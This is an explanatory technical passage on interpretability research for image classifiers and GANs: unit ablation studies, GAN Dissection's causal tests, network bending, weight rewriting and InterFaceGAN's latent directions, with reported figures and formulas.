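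### Damage to particular classes

Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun and two colleagues replied later in 2018 with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They repeated the ablations on AlexNet and ResNet-18 but measured the change in accuracy for each class. One unit in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally large classes, a fall of 23 points in one class takes only 0.06 points off overall accuracy, so the average can hide a large loss in a single class.

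Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed unit. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Accuracy on some classes rose slightly when a unit was removed, but these classes had no obvious connection to what the unit responded to.

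The largest of 365 changes will look substantial even if removal only shuffles predictions at random, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou, Sun and colleagues supplied one by rotating the layer's axes at random, as in the rotation test, and removing the new directions one at a time. The worst-affected class lost less accuracy than when they removed real units. They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing units at random made a negligible difference. They apparently chose the units using the same validation images on which they reported these drops, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

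The researchers then compared the damage with several properties of each unit in the scene-trained AlexNet, including its best IoU with any Broden concept and its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its weights).

| Units with a higher value of this property | Effect of removal on overall accuracy | Effect of removal on the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | less damage | more damage |
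| IoU with a concept | less damage | more damage, but a weaker relation |
| L1 norm | more damage | more damage |

The first row reconciles the two 2018 papers. Morcos and colleagues were right about overall accuracy, but selective units do matter to particular classes. In the second row, removing units that match a concept well, the property Network Dissection uses to label them, harms the worst-hit class less than removing the most class-selective units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest this is because units that match a concept well contribute to many classes.

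The researchers also tested whether a unit's labels reveal what the network uses it for. They took five AlexNets trained from different random starting weights and used three of them to fit a classifier that predicts which of the 365 classes removing a unit will harm most. On the other two networks, the classifier was right for 38.7% of units when it used their IoU scores for all the concepts and 38.1% when it used their class selectivity, a difference of three units out of 512. This is the paper's most direct evidence that concept labels carry information about a unit's role, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

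### Twenty units for recognising a ski resort

In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended the approach to groups of units in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16. They used balanced accuracy to measure how well the network distinguished one scene class from all the others.

They first removed each unit alone and ranked the units by how much accuracy on ski resorts fell. They used training images for the ranking and separate validation images for the later tests, so the result does not have the selection problem of the earlier search. The four most important units were labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

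| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units, about 4% of the layer, were therefore nearly both necessary and sufficient for this class. Other classes gave similar results. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy on that class averaged 53.0%. When they removed the other 492 instead, accuracy fell by only 3.6 points on average. Removing some of the least important units for a class improved accuracy on it.

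The 20 units serve more than ski resorts, even though removing them changes all-class accuracy only slightly. A fall of 0.7 points averaged over 365 classes is a total loss of roughly 250 points of single-class accuracy, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those. Most of the loss must come from other classes, presumably including scenes that also contain snow, mountains or trees.

With 77.7% balanced accuracy, the remaining 20 units can tell ski resorts from most scenes, but they may not be able to tell them from the most similar ones. Balanced accuracy averages false alarms over the other 364 classes, so a network that mistook every picture of one other snowy scene for a ski resort would lose only about 0.14 points.

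### What the ski resort result says about labels

Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by their effect on accuracy and looked up the labels afterwards. The experiment shows that the network relies on a small part of the layer for each class, and it would have shown this even if none of the 20 units had a label.

To relate importance to labels, the researchers separately counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. Units that were important to more classes had a higher IoU with their best concept, while units that were important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This fits the idea that the network represents scenes as combinations of shared objects, since a snow detector is useful for several kinds of scene. But this is a correlation, and a third property could contribute to both. For example, removing units with larger weights does more damage,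 and those units might also have clearer responses.

The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the earlier AlexNet result. If well-labelled units are important to many classes, removing them should harm overall accuracy more, yet Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that it did less harm. Gains in other classes might cancel the losses, or the two networks may differ, but neither paper settles the question.

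Bau and colleagues found further evidence that the classifier relies on few units by studying adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it. In 1,000 attacked images, peak activity changed most in the units important to the original class and to the false one. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, units for snow and mountains responded less, and units for beds responded more where there was no bed.

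A stricter test of labels would choose units by label and then remove them. The MILAN experiment on units for written text came closer to this because it used the units' descriptions to limit the candidates. Bau and colleagues chose units by label in their later work on image generators.

### Training networks without selective units

Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn the kind of unit being removed, whichever units are chosen, because the network was trained with those units in place. It can also underestimate the importance of a property that several units share, because the remaining units may compensate for the missing one. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) offered this redundancy as the reason removing selective units does little harm. Their evidence came from networks trained on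 CIFAR-10, and the pattern did not hold for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by controlling selectivity during training. They added the network's mean selectivity index $\mu_{SI}$ to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best setting lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 could lose about 60% of its selectivity with no drop in accuracy, and about 95% with a drop of 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

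The selectivity might have just moved from individual units into mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective mixtures, and found that these too became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of these mixtures hardly changed. Most object detectors in a classifier appear in those late layers, and the ski resort experiment used the last one.

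These results show that a network can classify well without class-selective units, but they do not contradict the ablations, which concern how an ordinary trained network uses its units. They also do not show that concept detectors are unnecessary, because the tree unit in the example above would incur only a modest penalty and Leavitt and Morcos did not measure IoU with concepts.

The timing of the penalty also matters. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first few passes through the data and then fell. Suppressing selectivity from the start significantly reduced the network's accuracy, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. The drop in accuracy conflicts with the improvement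 on Tiny ImageNet, possibly because the network and dataset were larger. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units in the early and middle layers are mostly leftovers from early training. Removing units from these layers in order of selectivity reduced accuracy less than removing them at random. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

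### Selective units that are also highly active

By 2022, ablation studies had found strong effects, weak effects and no effect. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier work had overlooked how active the units were. For each class, they sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how much more the units responded to that class than to others and by how active they were on average. They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

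In all four networks tested, the largest falls in rank came from removing the group of units that was both the most selective and the most active. Removing selective units with low activity had little effect. The size of the effect varied widely. "Bookcase" fell almost 300 places in one AlexNet layer, while "junco", a bird, never fell more than 60. In ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, several other groups also mattered.

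Hayne and colleagues also trained a simple classifier (a linear probe) to recognise each class from the activations of each group of units. The probes did well both with units that responded strongly to the class and with units that responded much less to it than to other classes. Yet removing the less responsive units did not affect how well the network identified the class. Finding information in a group of units is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

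Part of this result may be arithmetic, since zeroing a large value changes a layer's output more than zeroing a small one. But it also shows a limitation of Network Dissection, which sets a separate threshold for each unit and so ignores differences in scale. A unit with small activations and a unit with large ones can have the same mask, and therefore the same label and IoU, but very different effects on later layers.

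### Recent ablation studies

Methods published in 2026 increasingly choose units by their estimated effect on the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured the contribution of each unit to a ResNet-50's top answer. In its simplest form, the contribution is the unit's activation $h_j$ times the rate at which the output $y$ changes with it:

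$$c_j = h_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

The researchers used a refined version that averages over several steps, then trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together. They matched these groups to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and removed each group's most heavily weighted channels. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all classes, the researchers could eliminate recognition by removing fewer channels when they found the groups from contributions rather than activations.

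Contributions have an advantage in this comparison because they already estimate the effect of removal. Still, the comparison indicates how much activations leave out, and Network Dissection and most later labelling methods use only activations. Melander and colleagues also found that contributions did better in a vision transformer, but removing channels had weaker effects there than in convolutional networks.

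Removing units from an audio model gave results much like those of 2018. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), removing units specific to certain music genres changed accuracy on individual genres, while removing random units had no effect. Accuracy on "country" and "pop" improved. In a test on emotional speech, removing 22 units that responded to both anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both.

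A unit can also be important to a class because it lowers the class's score. Bau and colleagues found that the important units in VGG-16 were mostly more active on the classes they supported. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), however, ranked units in vision transformers by the size of their effect on a class's score and found many that lowered it. In one late block, the selected units had an average AUC of 0.351 for the class, where 0.5 would mean no relation, so they tended to be less active on images of the class than on others. The images that most activate such a unit may not show the class at all, and a label based on them would do little to explain why removing the unit changes the network's prediction.

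## Finding and switching units inside a GAN

Researchers can see the effect of removing a unit from a generator by looking at the generated image, whereas with a classifier they have to infer the unit's role from changes in accuracy. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues used this to test unit labels directly. They chose units whose activity matched an object, forced those units off or on, and measured how much of the object appeared in the images.

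"GAN Dissection" studies Progressive GANs, convolutional generators that first learn to make tiny images and then gain layers as the resolution rises. Each generator was trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms.

### Matching units to generated objects

Generated images come without labels, so Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline the objects in them. The model covered 336 object types, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials, and the researchers added object halves as extra parts. For each pair of unit and concept, they enlarged the unit's feature map, turned it into a mask and computed the IoU over 1,000 generated images.

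Network Dissection makes its masks by keeping a fixed share of each unit's highest values. Here the researchers instead chose a separate threshold for each unit $u$ and concept $c$:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I\big(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x)\big)}{H\big(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x)\big)}$$

In this formula, $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged feature map and $s_c(x)$ is the outline of the concept in image $x$. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the mask reduces uncertainty about the outline. The joint entropy $H$ is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if the mask and outline are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

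Suppose that trees cover 10% of all pixels and that a unit responds most strongly in the middle of trees. A strict threshold and a loose one might give these results:

| Share of pixels in the mask | Share of pixels in both mask and trees | $I/H$ | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The rule picks the loose threshold, although the strict mask contains only trees. Things that cover much of the picture, such as buildings, can therefore become labels, which a 0.5% mask would prevent. IoU scores also tend to be higher than in Network Dissection, so the two sets are not comparable.

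The researchers counted a unit as matching an object only if the IoU was above 0.05 and the pixel accuracy (the share of pixels on which mask and outline agree) was above 75%. This is a weak test for large objects. A mask that covers a random 12% of the pixels would pass for any object that also covers 12%, with an IoU of 0.06 and a pixel accuracy of 79%. The best matches have much higher IoUs. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and the tables differed in colour, shape, material and viewpoint. A unit in a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

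### Which layers hold object units

In a living-room generator with 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, except two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards units matched materials, edges and colours. In the kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues dissected in 2020, object units peaked in the fifth layer, which had 19 units for whole objects and 41 for parts of objects. The classifier in the same study had more units for whole objects than for parts.

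The units' labels were objects that belonged in the scenes each GAN generated. Kitchen generators had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. Often many units matched the same object. In the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room generator, 65 units in one layer matched sofas.

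Bau and colleagues also compared three versions of the Progressive GAN. One change gave the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary, which helps it detect a generator that keeps producing similar pictures. With this change, units matched over 40% more kinds of object, part and material. Normalising the activations at each position then raised the number of matching units by another 19%. Image quality improved along with these counts, and the number of matching units also grew as a bedroom generator was trained. Better generators may therefore have more object units, though three versions of one design are too few to establish this.

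### Forcing units off and on

A unit that is active wherever trees appear need not cause the trees. It might respond to the ground beneath them, for example, while other units determine what the generator draws. To test for causation, Bau and colleagues split the generator at one layer. The early layers turn the latent code into a set of feature maps $r$, and the later layers $f$ turn $r$ into the image. They then chose a set of units $U$ and a set of positions $P$, replaced the values there, and left all other values ($r_{\text{rest}}$) as they were:

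$$x_a = f(0,\, r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\, r_{\text{rest}})$$

The image $x_a$ shows the result of ablation, and $x_i$ shows the result of insertion. For each unit, the constant $k$ holds the average activation at positions where the object appears, with more weight on positions that the object covers more fully. Each object class has its own $k$.

The average causal effect (ACE) of the units on concept $c$ is the difference in how much of the concept the two images contain, averaged over latent codes and positions:

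$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

The researchers divide the difference between the concept's pixel share after insertion and after ablation by its usual share, so that rare and common objects can be compared. If trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, 14% after insertion and 5% after ablation, the ACE is (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.10 = 0.9. The formula counts only pixels of the chosen concept, so units could have a high ACE even if forcing them on or off damaged the rest of the picture.

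Objects usually depend on several units, but a layer of 512 units contains about $4 \times 10^{35}$ different sets of 20. The researchers therefore gave each unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that sets how far to force it:

$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r\big), \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r\big)$$

These replacements apply at the chosen positions only. A weight of 1 forces a unit completely, and a weight of 0 leaves it alone. Because the weights are continuous, gradient descent can adjust all of them together to minimise

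$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The second term, an L2 penalty, lowers the weights of units that contribute little. The search starts from each unit's IoU with the concept, divided by the highest IoU in the layer, so the best-matching unit starts at 1. Half of the training positions already show the object, and the rest lack it but would show it if every unit took its value from $k$. Without this selection, most positions would give no useful signal about a rare object such as a door. An L2 penalty rarely reduces many weights to exactly zero, so the researchers then keep only the 20 units with the highest weights.

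### What removing 20 units does

In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 of the 512 units in a layer removed most of the people, and ablating other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. The same procedure made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference-room chairs. In some scenes the windows only shrank, or paintings replaced them.

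Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that the scene must contain it. Almost every conference room has chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. Ablating a fixed number of units may also explain the difficulty. Ablating 20 units would leave at least 45 of the living-room generator's 65 sofa units intact, and an object that appears in nearly every training picture may well have more units than an optional one. Comparing how many units must be removed to erase each object would help separate the two explanations.

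In 2020 Bau and colleagues selected the 20 units in a church generator with the highest IoU for trees, without searching for weights. Ablating these units removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images, so labels alone can identify units with a large causal effect.

The images still looked realistic, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of a church. The researchers take this as a strong sign that the generator computes parts of the building that the finished picture hides. Later layers could also be filling the gap with whatever suits the surroundings. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021) switched off a group of units that draw eyes in a face generator, and skin appeared in their place. A face has no hidden skin behind the eyes, so the generator must have produced it to fit the context. The same process could produce a plausible wall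 where a tree was removed.

### Why a door appears on a wall but not in the sky

Insertion depends even more on context. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at a single position in the fourth layer of a church generator. Feature maps in this layer have 8 × 8 positions, so each position corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the finished image. They always inserted the same values, but the doors varied in size, style and orientation to suit the building. Where there was already a door, the insertion could make it larger.

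At most positions no door appeared. Insertions worked on buildings, especially where a window already existed, and failed in trees and in the sky. Bau and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2020 by testing every position in 10,000 images, setting each unit to its 99th-percentile value instead of $k$.

The researchers traced what happens to a failed insertion in the later layers. They made the same change at many positions in layer 4 and measured how much each later feature map changed relative to its usual magnitude. They then compared the insertions that produced a visible change with those that did not. The small initial change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In the last feature maps, at layer 14, the effect was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the work, describes the later layers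 as able to "veto" a door that does not fit its surroundings.

The trace locates the difference in the later layers but does not identify the mechanism, which the researchers list as an open question. Some units may cancel a misplaced door. Alternatively, the later layers' weights may not produce a door from a combination of door values and sky values, because training never required them to. In either case, a unit's effect depends on the values of the units around it, so the label "door unit" is accurate only where a door is suitable.

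### Removing the units behind visible errors

Progressive GANs often produce images with artifacts such as smears, stains or distorted objects. For each of the 512 units in one layer, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated it most. They marked the 20 units with the most noticeable artifacts, which took about ten minutes, and then ablated those units.

They measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using the features that a classifier computes for them:

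$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images, and a lower FID is better. Ablation lowered it from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Paid raters comparing images before and after the repair found the repaired image more realistic in 72.4% of judgements. For random units the figure was 49.9%, about what guessing would give. *On the Units of GANs* reports different figures for the same test, with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11 and raters preferring the repaired image in 79.0% of judgements.

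This test used 10,000 generated images that strongly activated the artifact units. Ablating those units should help most on such images, so the drop in FID does not measure how much the generator's ordinary output improves. Selecting images this way also produces an unusual set, which itself raises the FID. This second problem does not affect the raters' preference, because they compared pairs of images. The random baseline is also easy to beat, since random units were probably less active on these images than the artifact units. A stricter control would remove other units that were equally active.

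The researchers also tried to automate the selection. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also among the 20 that people had picked.

However, a unit with a high score does not necessarily cause artifacts. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found a unit with the fifth-worst FID in its layer whose images looked natural. They instead labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or flawed, trained a classifier on them, and used a heatmap of the areas that most influenced its decision as a rough outline of each flaw. They targeted the units whose activity overlapped most with these outlines. Their second method, sequential correction, weakens such units in each of the first several layers instead of zeroing them in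 one. The table gives the FID for 1,000 flawed images from each of three generators.

| Treatment of the flawed images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlap with flaws ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
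| Unflawed images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

For faces, ablating the units with the worst FID did more harm than good, and even sequential correction helped only slightly. When people relabelled the corrected images, they classed 47% to 55% as normal, depending on the generator.

Tousi and colleagues also found that each kind of flaw comes from several units. The top 20 units did not include those behind one texture error, which disappeared when the researchers picked out 15 units for it by hand. The units that produce flaws evidently produce other features too. Removing more units erased more of a stain in the sky but also degraded the trees and the church, and some corrections removed a person's glasses or changed the angle of the face.

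Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, looked for artifact-causing units without using labels. They observed that high unit values in flawed areas often drop quickly when the latent code changes slightly. They scored each unit by how sharply its values peak around the current code, then used sequential correction to weaken the 100 highest-scoring units in each of the first few layers. This brought the images closer to real photographs for all four StyleGAN2 generators they tested and for a Progressive GAN trained on faces, but moved them further away for Progressive GANs trained on bedrooms and churches.

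### How far the labels hold up

For one layer of a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human ones. Five to nine people described each unit's most activating images in one or two words. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. The method labeled 154 of these units with an IoU above 0.05, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. In 104 cases the label matched the people's word exactly, and most of the others differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" for "sofa".

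The 97% acceptance rate is high, but it excludes units that the method labelled and people did not agree on, so the check does not measure accuracy for those units. The 149 units with accepted labels make up 29% of the layer. As in other ratings of top images, people could also have accepted a label that was too broad.

The five rejected labels may not all be wrong. One unit seemed to represent sofas in its top 20 images, but over all 1,000 images its mask fell mostly on ceilings, and the method labelled it "ceiling". Some of the 47 units without a confident label responded to things the segmentation model has no label for, including one that was active on the white stripes at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures.

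The segmentation model can also fail when the generated images are poor, since it learned from real photographs. In an older bedroom generator, it labelled parts of distorted pictures as "sky", "ground" and "building". The researchers reduced these errors by ignoring units whose top images had an FID of 55 or more. Such errors can also affect ACE, because if an ablation distorts a tree until the model no longer recognises it, the measured tree area falls just as it would if the tree had disappeared.

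### Objects that no single unit covers

A correctly labeled unit is not necessarily responsible for every instance of its object. In the kitchen generator, unit 314 matched parts of windows. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used its highest value in each image to predict whether the image would have a large window, and were right 78.2% of the time. But the generator often drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units must be able to produce them.

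Combinations of units describe generated objects much more fully than single units do. In *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu and Zheng (2021) enlarged the feature maps of all layers to the size of the image, so that each pixel had a list of activation values. They then learned one weighted sum of these values per object class and assigned each pixel to the class with the highest sum. For most of the generators they tested, the outlines came within 3.5% of those from more complex, non-linear models. For StyleGAN-type generators of bedrooms and churches, the gap was below 8%. The outlines were also sharper than a single unit's because they drew on late, detailed layers as well as coarse middle ones. This shows that weighted sums of a generator's activations can locate objects, but not that the later layers use the same sums to draw them.

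Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, argue that single units may be too small to have a meaning of their own, because the activity of several can be tightly linked. They look for groups of units that can be changed together, and need no segmentation model to find them. Their method generates two images from codes $z_1$ and $z_2$, copies the values of a set of units $E$ from the second into the first, and records how much each pixel changes on average:

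$$\text{IM}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\big|\,Y_{E \leftarrow z_2}(z_1) - Y(z_1)\,\big|$$

Here $Y(z_1)$ is the original first image and $Y_{E \leftarrow z_2}(z_1)$ is the version with the copied values. The researchers computed such maps for a face generator, grouped the units that affected similar areas, and swapped whole groups between faces. The copied values occurred together in a real run of the generator, whereas setting units to zero or a constant $k$ at one position may create a combination that never arises naturally. An artifact in the result would then be weak evidence about the units' normal role.

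As in classifiers, redundancy can hide the importance of single units. If either of two units is enough to draw a window, removing just one changes nothing. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, address this with Shapley values, from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all combinations of the other units being present or absent, which would give each window unit half the credit. The researchers computed how much each of the 1,987 filters in a small face generator contributed to each pixel. Filters in the first layer contributed to high-level features of the face, and those in later layers to edges and textures. This need not conflict with the finding that the first layer of the living-room generator had almost no object units, because a unit can affect a face's overall form without matching any named object.

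### Network Bending

Units can be changed in many ways besides setting them to zero. Broad and colleagues insert an extra operation between two layers of a trained generator. It can multiply chosen feature maps by a number, invert them, or rotate, shrink or shift them like small pictures, and it affects every image the generator then makes. They call this method network bending, after circuit bending, in which musicians rewire electronic toys to get new sounds.

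A StyleGAN2 layer can have 512 units, so the researchers sort them into groups. They train a small network to summarise each feature map in ten numbers and recognise from those numbers which unit the map came from. Units with similar summaries have similar spatial patterns, and a standard clustering algorithm divides the units in each layer into three to five groups. In a face generator, one group controlled the eyes and another the nose. Shrinking the maps of the eye group produced a face with smaller eyes. The method needs no labels or segmentation model, so it also worked on a network that generates music.

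Broad and colleagues argue that ablation alone can miss what units do. In a church generator, setting one group of units to zero removed only a small piece of roof behind the foliage. Multiplying the same group's activations by five removed the trees and gave the church two prominent gables. So a weak response to ablation is poor evidence that units have no influence. But a factor of five can push activations far beyond their normal range, so the larger change may not reflect what the group does in an unaltered image.

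Unnatural values are part of the appeal for artists. For the video *Disembodied gaze*, artists ablated every group in one layer except the one for eyes, which left sharp eyes in a field of texture resembling hair and skin. Others have since bent newer generators. *Explainability-in-Action* (2025) applies the technique to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps. *AttentionBender* (2026) alters a video model's attention maps, which link parts of the picture to words in the prompt, and *Real-Time AttentionBender* (2026) lets users see the effects as they adjust the settings. These projects explore what a generator can produce, but they do not measure what individual units encode.

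### Rewriting a layer's weights

Forcing units changes a generator's activations each time it runs. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead changed the weights of one layer so that the generator would, for example, put trees on top of towers in every picture.

They treat the layer as a memory of pairs. A key $k$ is the list of activation values that enters the layer at one position, and the value $v$ is the small pattern of activations that the layer produces from it. In the simplest case $v = Wk$, where $W$ holds the weights. Similar places in different images, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys. To assign a new value $v_*$ to a key $k_*$ while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, the best new weights are

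$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The matrix $C$ records how the entries of the keys usually vary together, and the vector $\Lambda$ is set so that $W_1 k_* = v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^T C^{-1} k)$. The change is zero if $k$ has nothing in common with $k_*$ after $C^{-1}$ discounts the features that most keys share. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the researchers keep the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and find $\Lambda$ by optimisation.

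A user can specify such a change without seeing the mathematics by copying an object from one generated image, pasting it into another, and marking a few similar places where the change should also apply. The update takes about eight seconds. In a church generator, replacing domes with spires changed 92% of the dome pixels and had little effect elsewhere. Retraining all the weights on the same example changed only 41% of the dome pixels and disturbed the rest of the picture far more. Replacing domes with trees, a combination absent from the training photographs, succeeded for 49% of the dome pixels. An edit to make faces smile raised the share of smiling faces only from 78% to 84%.

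Ablation is a special case of this kind of edit. Setting unit $u$ to zero has the same effect as deleting the column of $W$ that multiplies it, which changes the weights along a single direction, the unit's own axis. The direction $C^{-1}k_*$, by contrast, can mix all the units. Bau and colleagues compared the two approaches on a StyleGAN2 church generator that had learned to reproduce stock-photo watermarks. They counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

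| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Weights changed along one direction | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to alter the churches, while the single direction left them largely intact. So in this generator, one mixture of units captured watermarks better than dozens of separate units. The separate units still helped the researchers find that mixture, because an image repaired by zeroing 30 of them served as the target for the new weights.

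The same method can change a relation between objects. The kitchen generator adds reflections to shiny tables when someone inserts a window. After one layer was updated along one direction, based on 15 pairs of scenes, inserting a window weakened the reflections instead. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies the approach to classifiers, for instance to make them recognise vehicles with wooden wheels.

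Copying and pasting cannot create a shape that the generator has never produced. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) therefore let users drag points on five to ten generated images, for example to stretch a cat's ears. They then adjust the generator's weights to reproduce the warped images, varying the colours and textures during training but keeping the shapes, so that the generator doesn't just memorise the examples. They can also add the weight changes from two edits to get both effects at once. Changing the weights can add new images to those the generator can make. When they instead searched for a latent code that would reproduce a drastically warped cat, the closest result was an ordinary cat with bigger eyes, because changing the code only selects among images the generator can already make.

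## Latent directions found with labelled attributes

Switching units on and off suits things with an outline, such as trees and doors. Age and head angle have no outline, so a segmentation model cannot mark them and IoU cannot match a unit to them. Shifting the latent code to change such attributes needs only a label for the whole image, such as "old" or "young".

Radford and colleagues found their directions by averaging the codes of a few hand-picked images. Later researchers instead used classifiers, which can score any number of generated images.

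### InterFaceGAN, step by step

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called InterFaceGAN in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They developed it on a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits.

1. They drew 500,000 random codes and generated a face from each.
2. A network trained on labelled photographs scored every face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses.
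3. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. They fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM) to 70% of these codes. An SVM finds the flat boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin.
5. They took the vector $n$ of length one at right angles to the boundary, and edited any code $z$ by moving it along $n$:

$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n$$

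For example, a positive $\alpha$ makes a face older, and a negative one makes it younger. The researchers discarded the middle of each ranking because the scoring network is unreliable on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones. They needed so many faces partly because this generator rarely produces faces with glasses.

The method assumes that an attribute's score rises in proportion to the code's signed distance from the boundary, $n^T z$. Shen and colleagues tested whether flat boundaries exist by checking them on the 6,000 clear cases they had held back and on the 480,000 faces outside the two extremes.

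| Attribute | Accuracy on clear cases | Accuracy on the other 480,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

Some of the errors on the other faces must come from the scoring network, whose labels were treated as correct. The rest may occur because the true boundary is curved. A rule that always answered "no glasses" would also be right for most faces, so the figure for glasses is less impressive than it looks.

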